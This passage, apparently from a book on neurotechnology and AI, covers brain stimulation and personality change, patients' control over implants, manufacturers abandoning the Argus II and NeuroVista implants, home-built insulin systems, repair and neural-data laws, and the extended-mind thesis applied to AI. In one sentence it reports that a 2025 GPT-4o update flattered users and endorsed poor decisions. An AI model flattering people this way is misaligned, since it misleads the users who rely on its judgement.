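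The US Food and Drug Administration approved such a system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. Its manufacturer, Medtronic (2025), called this the largest commercial launch of brain-computer interface technology ever. The company's account of its main trial, *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association* (2025), reports that the system was effective, safe over the long term and preferred by patients.

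*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* followed eight patients, who answered questions at home during two weeks on each kind of stimulation. As a group, they reported better overall well-being with adaptive stimulation, and six of them kept it. Only three patients showed a significant individual improvement in well-being and movement, so at least three of the six who kept it did not. All eight knew which kind they were getting, which may have affected their answers.

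Closed-loop treatment for depression is still experimental. In 2021 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, described one woman whose implant detected a pattern of brain activity that accompanied her worst symptoms and responded with a short burst of stimulation in another region. Such a device is designed to change mood, whereas a Parkinson's device can change it as a side effect.

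Nobody appears to have published interviews asking users of adaptive stimulators whether they still feel like themselves. The published interviews are with users of conventional stimulators, who could connect a new feeling with a recent appointment to adjust the device. Users of adaptive stimulators don't have that clue, because the current changes all day.

### Feeling restored and feeling estranged

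For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 people with OCD between six months and seven and a half years after surgery. They asked participants whether they had changed as a person, and let them decide what that meant. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged and one felt less herself. A woman called Lea in the study said that her compulsions used to come first, with her somewhere behind them, and that she was now in the foreground.

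These numbers can't show how common such experiences are among patients, because the researchers picked participants for variety and therapists recommended some who were good at describing their experiences. They do suggest that people can feel restored without fully recovering. Seven of the 18 had not improved enough to count as responders, yet at least four of these seven said they had become more themselves. An earlier report on the same interviews, *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015), covered changes in mood, confidence and assertiveness. Several people had also become more careless.

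People with Parkinson's disease have given more negative accounts. De Haan and colleagues cite a 2006 French study in which 19 of 29 patients felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. *I Miss Being Me* (Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues, 2017) reports in-depth interviews with 17 patients. Those who had felt most alienated by their illness before surgery also felt most estranged from themselves afterwards.

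The two groups also wanted different things from treatment. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that the same personality change can be a side effect in a movement disorder and part of the recovery in OCD. A patient who wanted steadier hands didn't ask to start blurting out opinions, but someone whom anxiety had kept silent for twenty years may have wanted to become more outspoken.

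Even patients who felt restored could find particular changes alien. One woman in the OCD study wanted sex far more often than before, and said it felt as if somebody else were standing next to her and having the desire. She told her therapist, who changed the settings, and the desire went away while she continued to benefit from the treatment. This made it fairly clear that the stimulation had caused the desire.

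Others could not tell whether they were still themselves. A woman called Janet had become blunter and less interested in other people, and had lost friends over it. She decided that this was probably still her, and that OCD had made her too accommodating. Twelve of the 18 patients had thought about how to settle such questions. Nine compared themselves with how they had been before the illness, which was difficult for those who had fallen ill as children. Some relied on what their families remembered. One woman judged by how pleased she was with her new behaviour, but this method will fail if the stimulation itself makes her pleased.

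Stimulation can change mood quickly. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* describes a patient who had been quite negative before the device was switched on and was thriving two minutes later. Patients would find it hard to mistake such a sudden change for their own doing. A change that builds up over weeks of adjustments is much harder to notice.

### Changes that only other people object to

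De Haan and colleagues describe a retired man they call Adrian, who had had OCD since he was 13. He estimated that stimulation removed about 95% of his compulsions. He became open and spontaneous, began going to parties with his wife, and switched from listening to the Rolling Stones to listening to Johnny Cash. He was very happy with these changes and believed he had become the man he would have been without the illness.

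The patient's wife was glad the compulsions had stopped but felt that he was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers in shops and on the street, and didn't notice when he was annoying people. The couple tried other stimulator settings, but the compulsions came straight back with each one.

A researcher who interviewed only Adrian would have recorded a successful treatment and a patient who fully agreed with his new behaviour. That record would have been accurate but incomplete. By the test of difference-making, the current strongly influenced how he behaved around other people, and he was in the state it had produced when he endorsed that behaviour.

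Dutch doctors published a more extreme case in 2004. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* recounts how a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease became permanently manic under stimulation and ran up serious debts. Medication did not help. His doctors considered him unable to give informed consent while the stimulator was on, so they asked him to choose while it was off, when he could think clearly but was severely disabled. He chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

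The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that the man may have felt more authentic under stimulation. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it rests on her interpretation and not on anything he reported. He may simply have preferred being able to move. Whatever his reason, he chose the stimulated state while the device was off, so that state did not produce the choice. This doesn't mean that he chose each thing he later did while manic.

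Some patients defend the stimulation fiercely. Mosley and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten Parkinson's patients and titled their paper "Woe Betides Anybody Who Tries to Turn me Down". *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, a review, includes these interviews.

Questionnaires show a similar gap between patients and their families. Pham, Solbakk and colleagues (2015), in *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, tested 40 patients before and three months after surgery. Relatives said the patients had become less likely to think before acting, but the patients' own ratings on this point had not changed. In another study that de Haan and colleagues discuss, six of 27 Parkinson's patients thought their personality had changed, while ten of about 23 caregivers thought the patient's personality had changed.

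The relatives may not always be right. Adrian's wife had never known him without OCD, so she was comparing him with a man shaped by the illness. Friends who dropped Janet when she began to speak her mind had lost a convenient friend, so they may not have been the best judges of which Janet was real. A disagreement between patient and family is a reason for the clinician to look more closely, but it doesn't establish which of them is mistaken.

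### The dispute over personality change

By the late 2010s, philosophers had written a great deal about brain stimulators changing who people are. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) went through more than 1,535 articles for evidence of this and concluded that the theory went far beyond the evidence. According to a reply by Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, only 12.5% of the first-hand studies provided significant support for a link between stimulation and personality change. None of the eight studies that had investigated such changes had a control group. Much of the rest relied on single cases, such as the manic Dutch patient.

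The imbalance has persisted. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a later review covering ten years, included 77 texts. Of these, 65 were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies, and two contained original quantitative data.

Without a control group, researchers can't easily separate the effects of the current from those of other changes that happen around the same time. Parkinson's disease damages brain regions involved in emotion, motivation and judgement, and both the disease and its treatments can alter mood and personality, as Kubu, Ford and colleagues (2019) explain in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*. The OCD patients in Amsterdam also received behavioural therapy, and many still took drugs at lower doses. Hope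 and close attention from a specialist team may also help. In one trial of DBS for severe depression, three of 15 patients responded to real stimulation and two of 14 to sham stimulation, though another trial found a difference between the two.

Relief from a disorder that organised every day may also make a patient feel like a stranger, even if the stimulation has no direct effect on personality. For *Identity challenges and 'burden of normality' after DBS for severe OCD*, Bosanac, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) interviewed a 30-year-old man and his father a year after the son's surgery. The "burden of normality" is the difficulty of adjusting to health, and to the expectations that come with it, after a long illness.

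Pugh and colleagues accept much of the criticism, including that such changes are relatively rare when doctors treat movement disorders. But they doubt that better trials could always separate direct effects from the effects of symptom relief. Researchers could switch the stimulator on and off and record symptoms and personality each time. If the personality changes without any relief, the current is probably causing the change directly. If the symptoms improve and the personality stays the same, relief is not enough to change it. But the two often change together, which fits either explanation. Deciding between them would require a comparison group whose symptoms had improved just as much without DBS. Hardly any such patients exist, because doctors mostly offer DBS when other treatments have failed.

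The OCD interviews contain an example of each kind. The woman's sexual desire went away under new settings while the benefit remained, so the current had probably been producing the desire directly. Adrian's lack of tact and his freedom from compulsions came and went together at every setting he tried. His tactlessness may be a direct effect of the current, or it may come from losing his fear of company after avoiding it for fifty years.

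Pugh and colleagues also argue that the cause of a change matters less than whether the change should concern us morally. This seems right for a doctor advising a patient who has no other treatment left, but it is less convincing on the question of control. If the current acts directly on how a patient treats other people, whoever sets the current can adjust that behaviour separately from the illness. If the change comes instead from relief from symptoms, the clinician can withdraw the relief but cannot finely adjust the behaviour.

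In *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, a reply to critics, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2020) argue that if unsubstantiated claims about personality change lead people to delay or refuse surgery, the writers who made those claims are partly responsible. This fear may not be hard to relieve. *Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Its Earlier Use for Parkinson's Disease* found that about one patient in ten had worried about personality change before surgery, and that the worry commonly faded after a fuller talk with the clinician.

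Both sides can be right, because they are mostly answering different questions. One patient who is manic with the device on and lucid with it off shows that stimulation can change a personality, but a handful of cases can't show how often it does, and philosophers who wrote as if it usually did were wrong. Existing studies may also have missed some changes. De Haan and colleagues note that researchers in the study of 27 Parkinson's patients first asked them whether DBS had changed their personality, yes or no, and apparently asked for details only if they said yes. A patient who had changed a good deal but felt more like himself would have said no.

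### Controls in the patient's hands

Most patients with Parkinson's disease can switch their stimulator off. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, studied how much more control they wanted. They recruited 52 people from a consecutive series of 59, which avoids interviewing only those with notable experiences. Before surgery, and three and six months after it, participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they wanted to control the settings and how much control they had over their lives.

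Patients' feeling of control over life rose, but their desire to control the device fell, although the researchers had expected both to rise. In the interviews, the proportion who gave reasons for wanting no control over the settings grew from 54% before surgery to 77% at six months. Many trusted the team, and some feared harming themselves or breaking the device. Patients whose feeling of control over life rose more tended to lose more of their desire to control the device, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31), so one change accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other.

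Participants also changed their minds about what counted as control. Before surgery, several said an on/off switch would give them no control at all, but by the end some of them felt that it gave them primary control. This change makes the ratings harder to compare over time. Participants may have come to understand the device better, or they may have lowered their standard to fit what they had.

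Merner and colleagues describe similar findings from a 2016 study, in which Klein and others held focus groups with eight people and individual interviews with seven who had conventional stimulators for depression or OCD, and asked them about future closed-loop systems. Most did not want sole or primary control over the stimulation and preferred to leave the settings to the clinical team. A patient who hands over the settings can still direct the treatment by asking for less tremor, like the passenger who names an address. With a treatment for mood, it is harder to state the goal in advance and to check afterwards that the device has met it.

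The off switch gives most of these patients only a weak veto over the stimulator. Merner and colleagues report that patients at their hospital rarely used it, or were rarely advised to, because symptoms return without stimulation. Adrian could have stopped being tactless at any time by switching his stimulator off, but his compulsions would have returned. Because switching off stops the whole treatment, it protects patients against disaster but is of little use against a side effect that is merely unwelcome.

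Finer controls also have limits. In *Lived experiences, depression, and quality of life in Korean women*, a woman with Parkinson's disease described turning her stimulator up to improve her speech, then having to turn it down because her body began to move too much. She could choose any setting in the available range, but none gave her clear speech without excess movement.

Pugh and colleagues identify a further limit, which is the patient's state when she decides whether to continue treatment. A daily pill wears off, so the person taking it regularly experiences life with less of the drug and has to act to continue. A stimulator keeps running unless someone stops it, and the patient usually makes that decision while stimulated. If stimulation has made her less inclined to worry, that includes worrying about the stimulation itself.

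### Family and clinicians as a second memory

Patients can't always tell what has changed in themselves, so some philosophers argue that we should stop expecting them to do it alone. On the relational view of autonomy, which Goering and others applied to brain stimulation in 2017, people govern their own lives partly through relationships with those who know them. Needing a wife or a doctor to point out a change would therefore not make a patient less autonomous.

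*The Role of Family Members in Psychiatric Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* supports this with interviews. Relatives helped recipients make sense of new experiences and fit them into their life stories, even when the changes were expected and good. Philosophers call this "holding" someone's identity. Many of the OCD patients also did not notice that they were spending less time on compulsions until a therapist or someone else told them.

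However, DBS changes relatives' lives too, so they have an interest in the outcome. Half of the caregivers in *Exploring the Caregiver Role after Deep Brain Stimulation Surgery for Parkinson's Disease* described a restored sense of self and agency, but some found it distressing to hand responsibility back to their spouses. Someone who has run the household for ten years may see a partner's recovered independence as a symptom.

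De Haan and colleagues make a stronger objection to the view that a change belongs to a person once it fits their life story. People can fit almost anything into a story. If the patient and family find a convincing one for the change, nobody may think to ask the clinician to adjust the stimulator's settings, even when the settings are the problem. De Haan and colleagues want therapists to ask routinely whether a change feels like the patient's own and whether the people at home agree, but they leave it to the therapist to weigh the answers.

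That gives the therapist a great deal of influence. *Effective Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Requires Clinical Expertise* describes how clinicians adjust the settings over many sessions until they see the change they want in the patient's behaviour, emotions and engagement. Their idea of a recovered person therefore helps determine when they stop. An adaptive device for depression would need some version of that idea programmed in beforehand as a threshold.

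### Looking for an influence that feels natural

As with feelings of control over a movement, a patient's report that something feels wrong is better evidence than a report that all is well. The woman who said her desires weren't hers gave her therapist a reason to change the settings, and the result confirmed what she had said. Patients can be mistaken about the cause, since illness and recovery also make people feel strange, but their complaints identify a change that someone can test.

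We would expect contentment both from a patient whom the treatment has freed to act as he always wanted and from one whose standards have shifted along with his behaviour. The people who wrote with a biased assistant mostly denied that it had influenced them, even though they could see its words on the screen. A patient has nothing comparable to inspect. De Haan and colleagues suggest that new behaviour may escape notice because it feels so natural. Some patients come to think of the device as part of the body, like an artificial hip. One woman with epilepsy felt that she had lost part of herself when she had to give up an implant that warned her of seizures.

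Adaptive stimulators could provide better evidence because they can record the current they deliver. They change the current in response to brain activity, which may vary with mood anyway, so current and mood could rise and fall together even if the current had no effect on mood. Comparing the record with a diary of the patient's moods would therefore mislead. Researchers would have to hold the current steady during randomly chosen periods and compare those periods with the rest. The patient would consent beforehand but wouldn't know when these periods occurred. Relatives who didn't know the schedule could also keep a diary of the patient's moods.

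This would show whether the current was influencing the patient, but not whether the patient would have wanted it to. Patients could record their wishes before surgery by listing the changes they hope for, those they would put up with, and those they would want a doctor to reverse even if they objected at the time. They might reasonably revise the list later, as people do after any large change in their lives. But a clinician faced with a contented patient and a worried wife would have a statement the patient made before the current could influence it.

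## Cases in which the manufacturer decided

A patient can list in advance the changes she would want reversed, but somebody must be able to reverse them. Her clinician can adjust the stimulator only with the manufacturer's software, within limits the manufacturer set, and only while somebody supplies batteries and parts. Trials and interviews mostly take place while the device is still supported, so most of what we know about losing that support comes from journalism, company filings and a few case reports.

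### The Argus II retinal implant

The Argus II gave crude vision to people who had lost their sight to retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease that destroys the light-sensitive cells of the retina. A camera in a pair of glasses sent video to a processor on the user's belt, which reduced each picture to 60 black-and-white pixels. The glasses sent this pattern wirelessly to an implant in the eye, where 60 electrodes stimulated the surviving cells, and the user saw shifting patches of grey. Users depended on the manufacturer much as users of a decoder or a copilot do, although the Argus II's processor did no guessing.

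Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris investigated what happened to these users for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, in an article that StatNano (2022) republished. The manufacturer, Second Sight Medical Products of Los Angeles, won European approval in 2011 and US approval in 2013. It charged about $150,000 for the device in the United States, and more than 350 people worldwide received one. Results varied widely. Terry Byland, who has an implant in each eye, told Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022) that he could see the lines of a crosswalk and stay between them. Another user found the device distracting and stopped using it after a couple of years.

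Barbara Campbell had used her Second Sight retinal implant for four years when, in 2013, she heard a few beeps while changing trains in the New York subway and her vision disappeared. The company tried to repair the system and failed. She left the failed implant in her eye because she thought another operation was too risky. Second Sight was still in business and had just won US approval, so her loss was a technical failure rather than abandonment, but it showed that nobody could repair the part inside the eye.

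Users also expected the device to improve. During tests in 2016 and 2017, Byland heard about software that would raise his 60 pixels to around 250, and other users heard about thermal imaging and face recognition. According to Strickland, none of these upgrades came. In July 2019, Second Sight wrote to users that it was phasing out the Argus II to concentrate on Orion, an implant that stimulates the brain directly. It assured them that it would keep a full support team and had secured supplies for their devices. In a press release, it also promised continued support to Argus users worldwide.

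Eight months later the company ran out of money. On 30 March 2020 it laid off most of its remaining employees and announced plans to wind down, and within weeks it was auctioning its manufacturing equipment, laptops and shelves. It did not tell its users. Ross Doerr, who had received his implant in 2019 and was looking forward to a software upgrade, learned from his rehabilitation therapist that she and her colleagues had just lost their jobs and that he would not get the upgrade.

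Doerr then developed severe vertigo, and his doctor wanted an MRI scan to rule out a brain stem tumour. MRI magnets can interact with the implant, so clinics had instructions to consult Second Sight first, but nobody there answered. He had a CT scan instead, which found nothing, but he says he still doesn't know whether he has a tumour. Upworthy Science reports that he has mostly stopped using the implant, partly because he is afraid of wearing it out.

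In November 2020 Jeroen Perk, a Dutch user who wore his system for up to nine hours a day, dropped his processor and it shattered. He asked other European users for help. A former user and a doctor with a spare processor responded, and his system was working again by February. While it worked, Perk decided where to look and how to act on what he saw, without any influence from Second Sight. But the company controlled the supply of processors, and he could not see without one.

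### Whether the company had a choice

In *Your eyes will be discontinued*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg asks what a company owes people whose bodies include its product. BioEdge (2026) quotes his answer that a moral duty to support implants "leads nowhere" if the company is bankrupt, because nobody has a duty to do what they can't do.

The company's accounts partly support his claim. In Foundation Fighting Blindness' *Second Sight Agrees to Merger to Maintain Retinal and Cortical Prostheses Programs* (2022), Second Sight reports that it spent more than $300 million on artificial vision over 24 years, while the Argus II brought in less than $32 million, or about $90,000 per user. By May 2020 the staff had shrunk from more than 120 people to 12, who could hardly have designed new software or rebuilt a factory.

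However, Second Sight raised $57.5 million from investors in June 2021 and promised to spend it on the brain implant. The company had some spare glasses and processors, but Strickland and Harris (2022) report in *How an investigation gave voice to people* that it wrote to US users about them only after learning that the two reporters were contacting its customers. A letter to a few hundred people costs very little, so lack of money may explain why Doerr got no upgrade, but not why he had to hear about it from his therapist or why users went so long without knowing about the spare parts.

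In November 2019 Second Sight applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to change the glasses and processor. The FDA approved the new design in February 2021, but the company had auctioned its equipment long before then, so the approval was of little use.

In August 2022, Second Sight merged with Nano Precision Medical, which was developing drug implants, to form Vivani Medical. The new company's main priority is the drug implants, according to its *Form 10-K*, and it moved the vision technology into a subsidiary called Cortigent. An *IEEE Spectrum* follow-up, republished by StatNano (2023), found that Argus II users could expect a dwindling supply of replacement parts and no upgrades. Cortigent had 14 staff then, and MedTech Dive reports that it had seven by December 2024. The *Argus II Video Processing Unit (VPU)* entry in AccessGUDID, the US government's device database, lists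 the processor as no longer in commercial distribution.

Cortigent may soon change hands again. In July 2026 Vivani agreed to merge it with ClearOne, a company that had already sold its conferencing business and had little left besides its stock-market listing. In *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home*, Koff (2026) notes that Cortigent has no operating revenue and that its auditors doubt it can survive. ClearOne hopes to raise between $10 million and $15 million from investors, but had not completed the offering when it issued its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) in September. Koff expects that sum to pay for early work on the brain implant and preparations for a trial. A retinal user whose processor breaks depends on old stock held by a company whose future is uncertain.

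### How far the Argus II case generalises

One case is enough to show that a manufacturer can have and use this power. The company's statements confirm the phase-out, the layoffs and the rationing of parts, so the evidence for these events does not depend on users' memories.

The investigation doesn't show how often users lose a working device in this way. Strickland and Harris found users through the enthusiastic news stories that had followed many of the operations, and interviewed half a dozen of them. People in such stories had probably done better than average and so had more to lose. The reporters also analysed 90 reports of problems with the device in an FDA database, and nearly 80% mentioned surgery. But of 244 patients followed after approval, 83% had no serious medical event within two years. Neither figure measures how many people went without vision because they couldn't replace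 a processor.

Harris told Science Friday that nobody knows how many people still have an Argus II. A register of implants could provide that number by recording who still uses each device. It would also record when the manufacturer stopped supporting the device and how long users waited for parts.

### An implant that warned of seizures

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, was diagnosed with severe epilepsy at three. The ethicist Frederic Gilbert says in Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* that she barely left the house before she joined a trial of an implant made by NeuroVista, an American company. Surgeons implanted the device in 15 people in 2010 and 2011. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, a program estimated the risk of a seizure, and a handheld unit showed the risk as a coloured light. The device did nothing else. Leggett decided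 whether to take medication, stay at home or carry on, using information that only the device could give her.

Leggett used the implant happily for three years. According to the *New Yorker* article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, her neurologist told her in 2013 that NeuroVista had run out of funding and that the device would have to come out. *MIT Technology Review* reported in 2023 that she and her husband had tried to buy it and were willing to remortgage their house. She later said that she and the device had become one.

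She agreed to have the implant removed, but only after NeuroVista's failure had taken away the option she wanted. The headline in *MIT Technology Review*, which stated that surgeons removed it against her will, therefore needs qualifying. The trial team let her keep the implant as long as they could, and she felt that everyone involved was sympathetic. Her power to refuse the operation meant little in practice, because there would have been no company to help if the battery had run out, a wire had broken or the site had become infected.

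Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook argued in 2023 that the removal might have violated Leggett's human rights. In their view, the company had helped to create a new person, who ended when the device was removed. One woman's account, given after she lost something she valued, is thin evidence for such a strong claim. People also grieve when an effective drug leaves the market, and we don't usually conclude that the manufacturer has ended a person. Some of the six trial participants Gilbert had interviewed earlier had felt distressed by the device or estranged from themselves, so not everyone shared Leggett's attachment. The weaker claim, that she lost an ability she had built her life on, is hard to dispute and needs no theory of personal identity.

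A right to keep the implant would not have solved her problem either, because she would still have needed someone with the parts, knowledge and money to replace its battery and maintain it.

### Data, defaults and access

A manufacturer can control a device through spare parts, software updates, data, default settings and access. Perk's shattered processor is an example of control through spare parts, and Doerr's cancelled upgrade is an example of control through software updates.

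Control over data affects what users can learn before they agree to surgery. Aries Arditi, a vision scientist who helped run the clinical trial of the Argus II, studied nearly all the US participants and found weaknesses in the vision it gave them. He told the *IEEE Spectrum* reporters that Second Sight would not let him publish. The company says it disagreed with his analysis and discouraged him from publishing. On either account, people deciding whether to have the surgery did not see a study that might have changed their minds.

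A default gives the manufacturer less control than a fixed setting does, because users can change it. Programmers can replace Claude Code's default reviewer, just as participants in the joystick study could turn the dial, but Anthropic decides for everyone who keeps the default.

Control over access is the most complete kind of control, since a user who loses access loses everything else with it. The man with the speech implant could use it only when the research team's rules allowed someone to connect it. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers can withdraw access from all users at once. Humane, an American start-up, sold a small computer called the AI Pin that people wore on their clothes and spoke to throughout the day. In February 2025 it announced the sale of most of its assets to HP and gave owners ten days' notice that the pins would stop connecting to its servers. Afterwards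 the owners still had working hardware that could display its battery level, but they could not make it answer a question.

A company can also replace an assistant while keeping its name. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models ChatGPT users could choose. Many people relied on GPT-4o's manner, for companionship or as a writing partner, and they objected so strongly that OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, noting that only about one user in a thousand still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was still hundreds of thousands of people, and most free users had not been able to choose it.

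The reversal in August shows that users of a popular product can have some influence when enough of them complain. The 350 users of the Argus II had no comparable influence. OpenAI had also used its control over updates to protect people. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o flatter users and endorse poor decisions, and the company withdrew it within days. Users who could have frozen their assistant at that version would have kept the flattery, which some of them would have liked.

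### People who took control of their own insulin

Some people with type 1 diabetes have taken control of the rules their devices follow. They wear a sensor that measures glucose and a pump that delivers insulin, and for years manufacturers sold the two without a program to connect them. Dana Lewis, an American with diabetes, began by making her glucose monitor's alarm louder because she feared sleeping through it. By the end of 2014, she and two collaborators had a program that read the sensor, predicted her glucose and adjusted the pump. They published the design in 2015 as OpenAPS, and other volunteers wrote related programs.

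Users of these programs can read the code, choose their own glucose target and decide when to install an update, so they have far more power over the rules than an Argus II user had. But most run code that a small group of volunteers wrote, and few could check it line by line. They also need commercial sensors and pumps, so a manufacturer could shut them out by changing the radio link on its devices.

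A trial by Burnside and colleagues, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, tested one of the open-source programs in 97 children and adults. After 24 weeks, the group that used the program had glucose levels in the target range for about three hours and 20 minutes more each day than the comparison group, a difference of 14 percentage points. No one in either group needed another person's help for dangerously low glucose. But the researchers supplied and supported the equipment, so the trial provides little evidence about the risk that people will assemble a system wrongly at home.

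In 2019 the FDA warned patients against unauthorised combinations of devices after one person received repeated overdoses of insulin and needed medical help. The early home-built insulin systems also relied on old Medtronic pumps that accepted radio commands from other equipment. A stranger nearby could have sent commands the same way, so Medtronic had good reason to consider this a security flaw, and it recalled the pumps in 2019.

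In 2023 the FDA cleared a version of one of these programs for general use, which suggests that control by users and control by regulators can be combined. Repeating this with a brain implant would be harder. Many thousands of people use the same few insulin pumps, so a volunteer's work helps a large group, and all the parts of a pump system that fail are outside the body. Some clinicians have tried something similar for the Argus II. Gislin Dagnelie of Johns Hopkins University set up a network that is experimenting with thermal cameras and AI object recognition for existing users, but a better camera can't repair a failed electrode in the implant.

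### What manufacturers have to fear

A manufacturer that publishes its designs takes on risks. If a user modifies a stimulator and is hurt, the family may sue the manufacturer, which may find it difficult to prove that the modification caused the injury. Open radio links make attacks easier unless the designer adds a way to check who is sending the commands. Competitors may also copy the design, which matters to investors who have waited twenty years for a return.

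Regulation also makes small changes expensive. The FDA took about 15 months to approve Second Sight's new glasses and processor, though the file classed the application for a 75-day review. The company's collapse during that time may have caused much of the delay. Even so, a manufacturer with 350 customers must meet many of the same requirements as one with 100,000.

These reasons for a company to control changes to its device are much weaker once it stops supporting the device. A company that will never sell another Argus II has few sales to lose to a competitor, and a user with no working processor already faces a greater harm than the locks were supposed to prevent.

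### Remedies and where they stand

The most direct remedy would be to require manufacturers to pay for support in advance. If Second Sight had set aside $15,000, a tenth of the device's US price, for each of 350 users, the fund would have held about $5.3 million. A support team of 12 people costing $150,000 each a year would have used it up in just under three years, even without buying any parts. A larger deposit would have raised the price of a device that was already losing money. A levy on all implant makers would spread the cost, but successful companies would pay for the failures of others.

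No general rule in the United States requires such a fund, and Harris described the legal responsibility for supporting the Argus II as unclear. Since January 2025, manufacturers in the European Union have had to give six months' warning before they stop supplying a medical device, if stopping could cause serious harm. They must warn the authorities and the hospitals and doctors they supply. This rule would have given Argus II clinics time to collect spare parts, but it doesn't require anybody to keep making them.

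Open interfaces would help another company or a group of users take over support. A manufacturer could deposit its software and the specification of its wireless link with a third party, which would release them if support ended. Perk could then have gone to an electronics workshop instead of depending on a lucky reply. This is still mostly a proposal, and a small market might not attract a successor even then.

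Repair laws have advanced further for other products than for implants. Colorado passed a law in 2022 that gives owners of powered wheelchairs access to parts, tools and manuals. The European Union's repair directive, which began to apply in July 2026, covers goods such as washing machines and phones but not implants. In 2024, US copyright officials renewed an exemption that allows people to bypass software locks to repair medical devices. The exemption removes one legal obstacle but doesn't require a manufacturer to supply the part or explain how the device works.

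Laws written for neurotechnology mostly protect data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. These measures limit what a company may do with recordings, but they would not have kept Leggett's implant running. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It asks governments to protect freedom of thought and mental privacy, but it is not binding, and a patient could not use it to make a company supply a processor.

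Sandberg wants patients to consent to a device's economic and technical future as well as to the surgery, which would require no new law. Andre Witkin of Tufts Medical Center told *IEEE Spectrum* that clinicians had not discussed the manufacturer's possible collapse with Argus II patients because it had not occurred to the clinicians. Better information would let people refuse, though someone who has been blind for twenty years and has no other treatment may accept almost any terms. Doerr told Science Friday that he now understands "lifetime support" to mean the lifetime of the company.

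Patients in Europe may soon face this decision about a newer retinal implant, PRIMA. It won approval there in July 2026, according to TechSpot's *A new brain-computer implant is helping blind seniors see again* (2026). Its original developer, the French company Pixium Vision, went into liquidation in January 2024, according to the legal notes in Vivani Medical's accounts. Development of PRIMA continued because another company, Science Corporation, took it over. Before surgery, a patient could reasonably ask who would supply a new processor if Science Corporation stopped doing so, and whether anyone has set aside money for it.

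## Whether the AI can count as part of the user's mind

Rita Leggett said that she and her seizure-warning implant had become one. Most people would take this as a figure of speech, but some philosophers think an object outside the brain can literally be part of a person's mind. If an AI can be part of the user's mind in this way, its contribution to a decision is the user's own. Asking whether the human or the AI decided would then make no more sense than asking whether a woman or her memory chose a restaurant.

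### The parity principle

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, compare three ways of working out whether a falling shape in the video game Tetris will fit a gap. A player can rotate the shape in her imagination, press a button that rotates it on the screen or, in an imagined future, use a brain implant that rotates it as fast as the computer does. They cite David Kirsh and Paul Maglio's calculation that a quarter turn takes about 300 milliseconds with the button and about 1,000 in the head. Players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits, so pressing it can serve the same purpose as rotating the shape mentally. Clark and Chalmers argue that if the rotation counts as thinking when an implant does it, it should also count when the button does it, because only the location differs.

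The general rule, called the parity principle, is that a process outside the head is part of someone's thinking if it would count as part of their thinking were it inside.

Clark and Chalmers's best-known example extends this from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. They think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. They then imagine a twin who is identical to Otto from the skin inwards but whose notebook says 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the notebook makes a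 difference in this input-swap test.

Many people reply that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark answers that we could just as well say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory. Nobody describes her that way, because she simply uses her memory, and Otto has come to use the notebook in the same way.

### What would follow for AI

Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto is a system made up of a man and a notebook. By the same reasoning, the AI that suggested "Could I let you know next week?" might be part of the mind of the woman who accepted those words, and the joke about the bouquet of carrots would be Bradford Smith's own.

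In *AI Extenders* (2019), Hernández-Orallo and Vold applied this idea to AI. They write A + E for a person and an AI system that work together, and A[E] for a person whom the system extends. What A + E creates belongs to both, but what A[E] creates should belong to A alone. They point out that letting an assistant handle personal messages, which some critics find deceptive, looks different if the sender is A[E], because the sender has not handed the message to anyone else.

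They also warn that companies might welcome this conclusion. If the AI is only a part of the user, the user answers for its mistakes and the developer is less responsible. Companies would also have a reason to employ extended humans wherever the law forbids an autonomous system. For example, a ban on autonomous weapons might not cover a soldier who does little except approve what the machine selects. These concerns are a good reason to want demanding conditions for what counts as part of a mind, though they don't make the thesis false.

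### A notebook, a decoder and a chatbot

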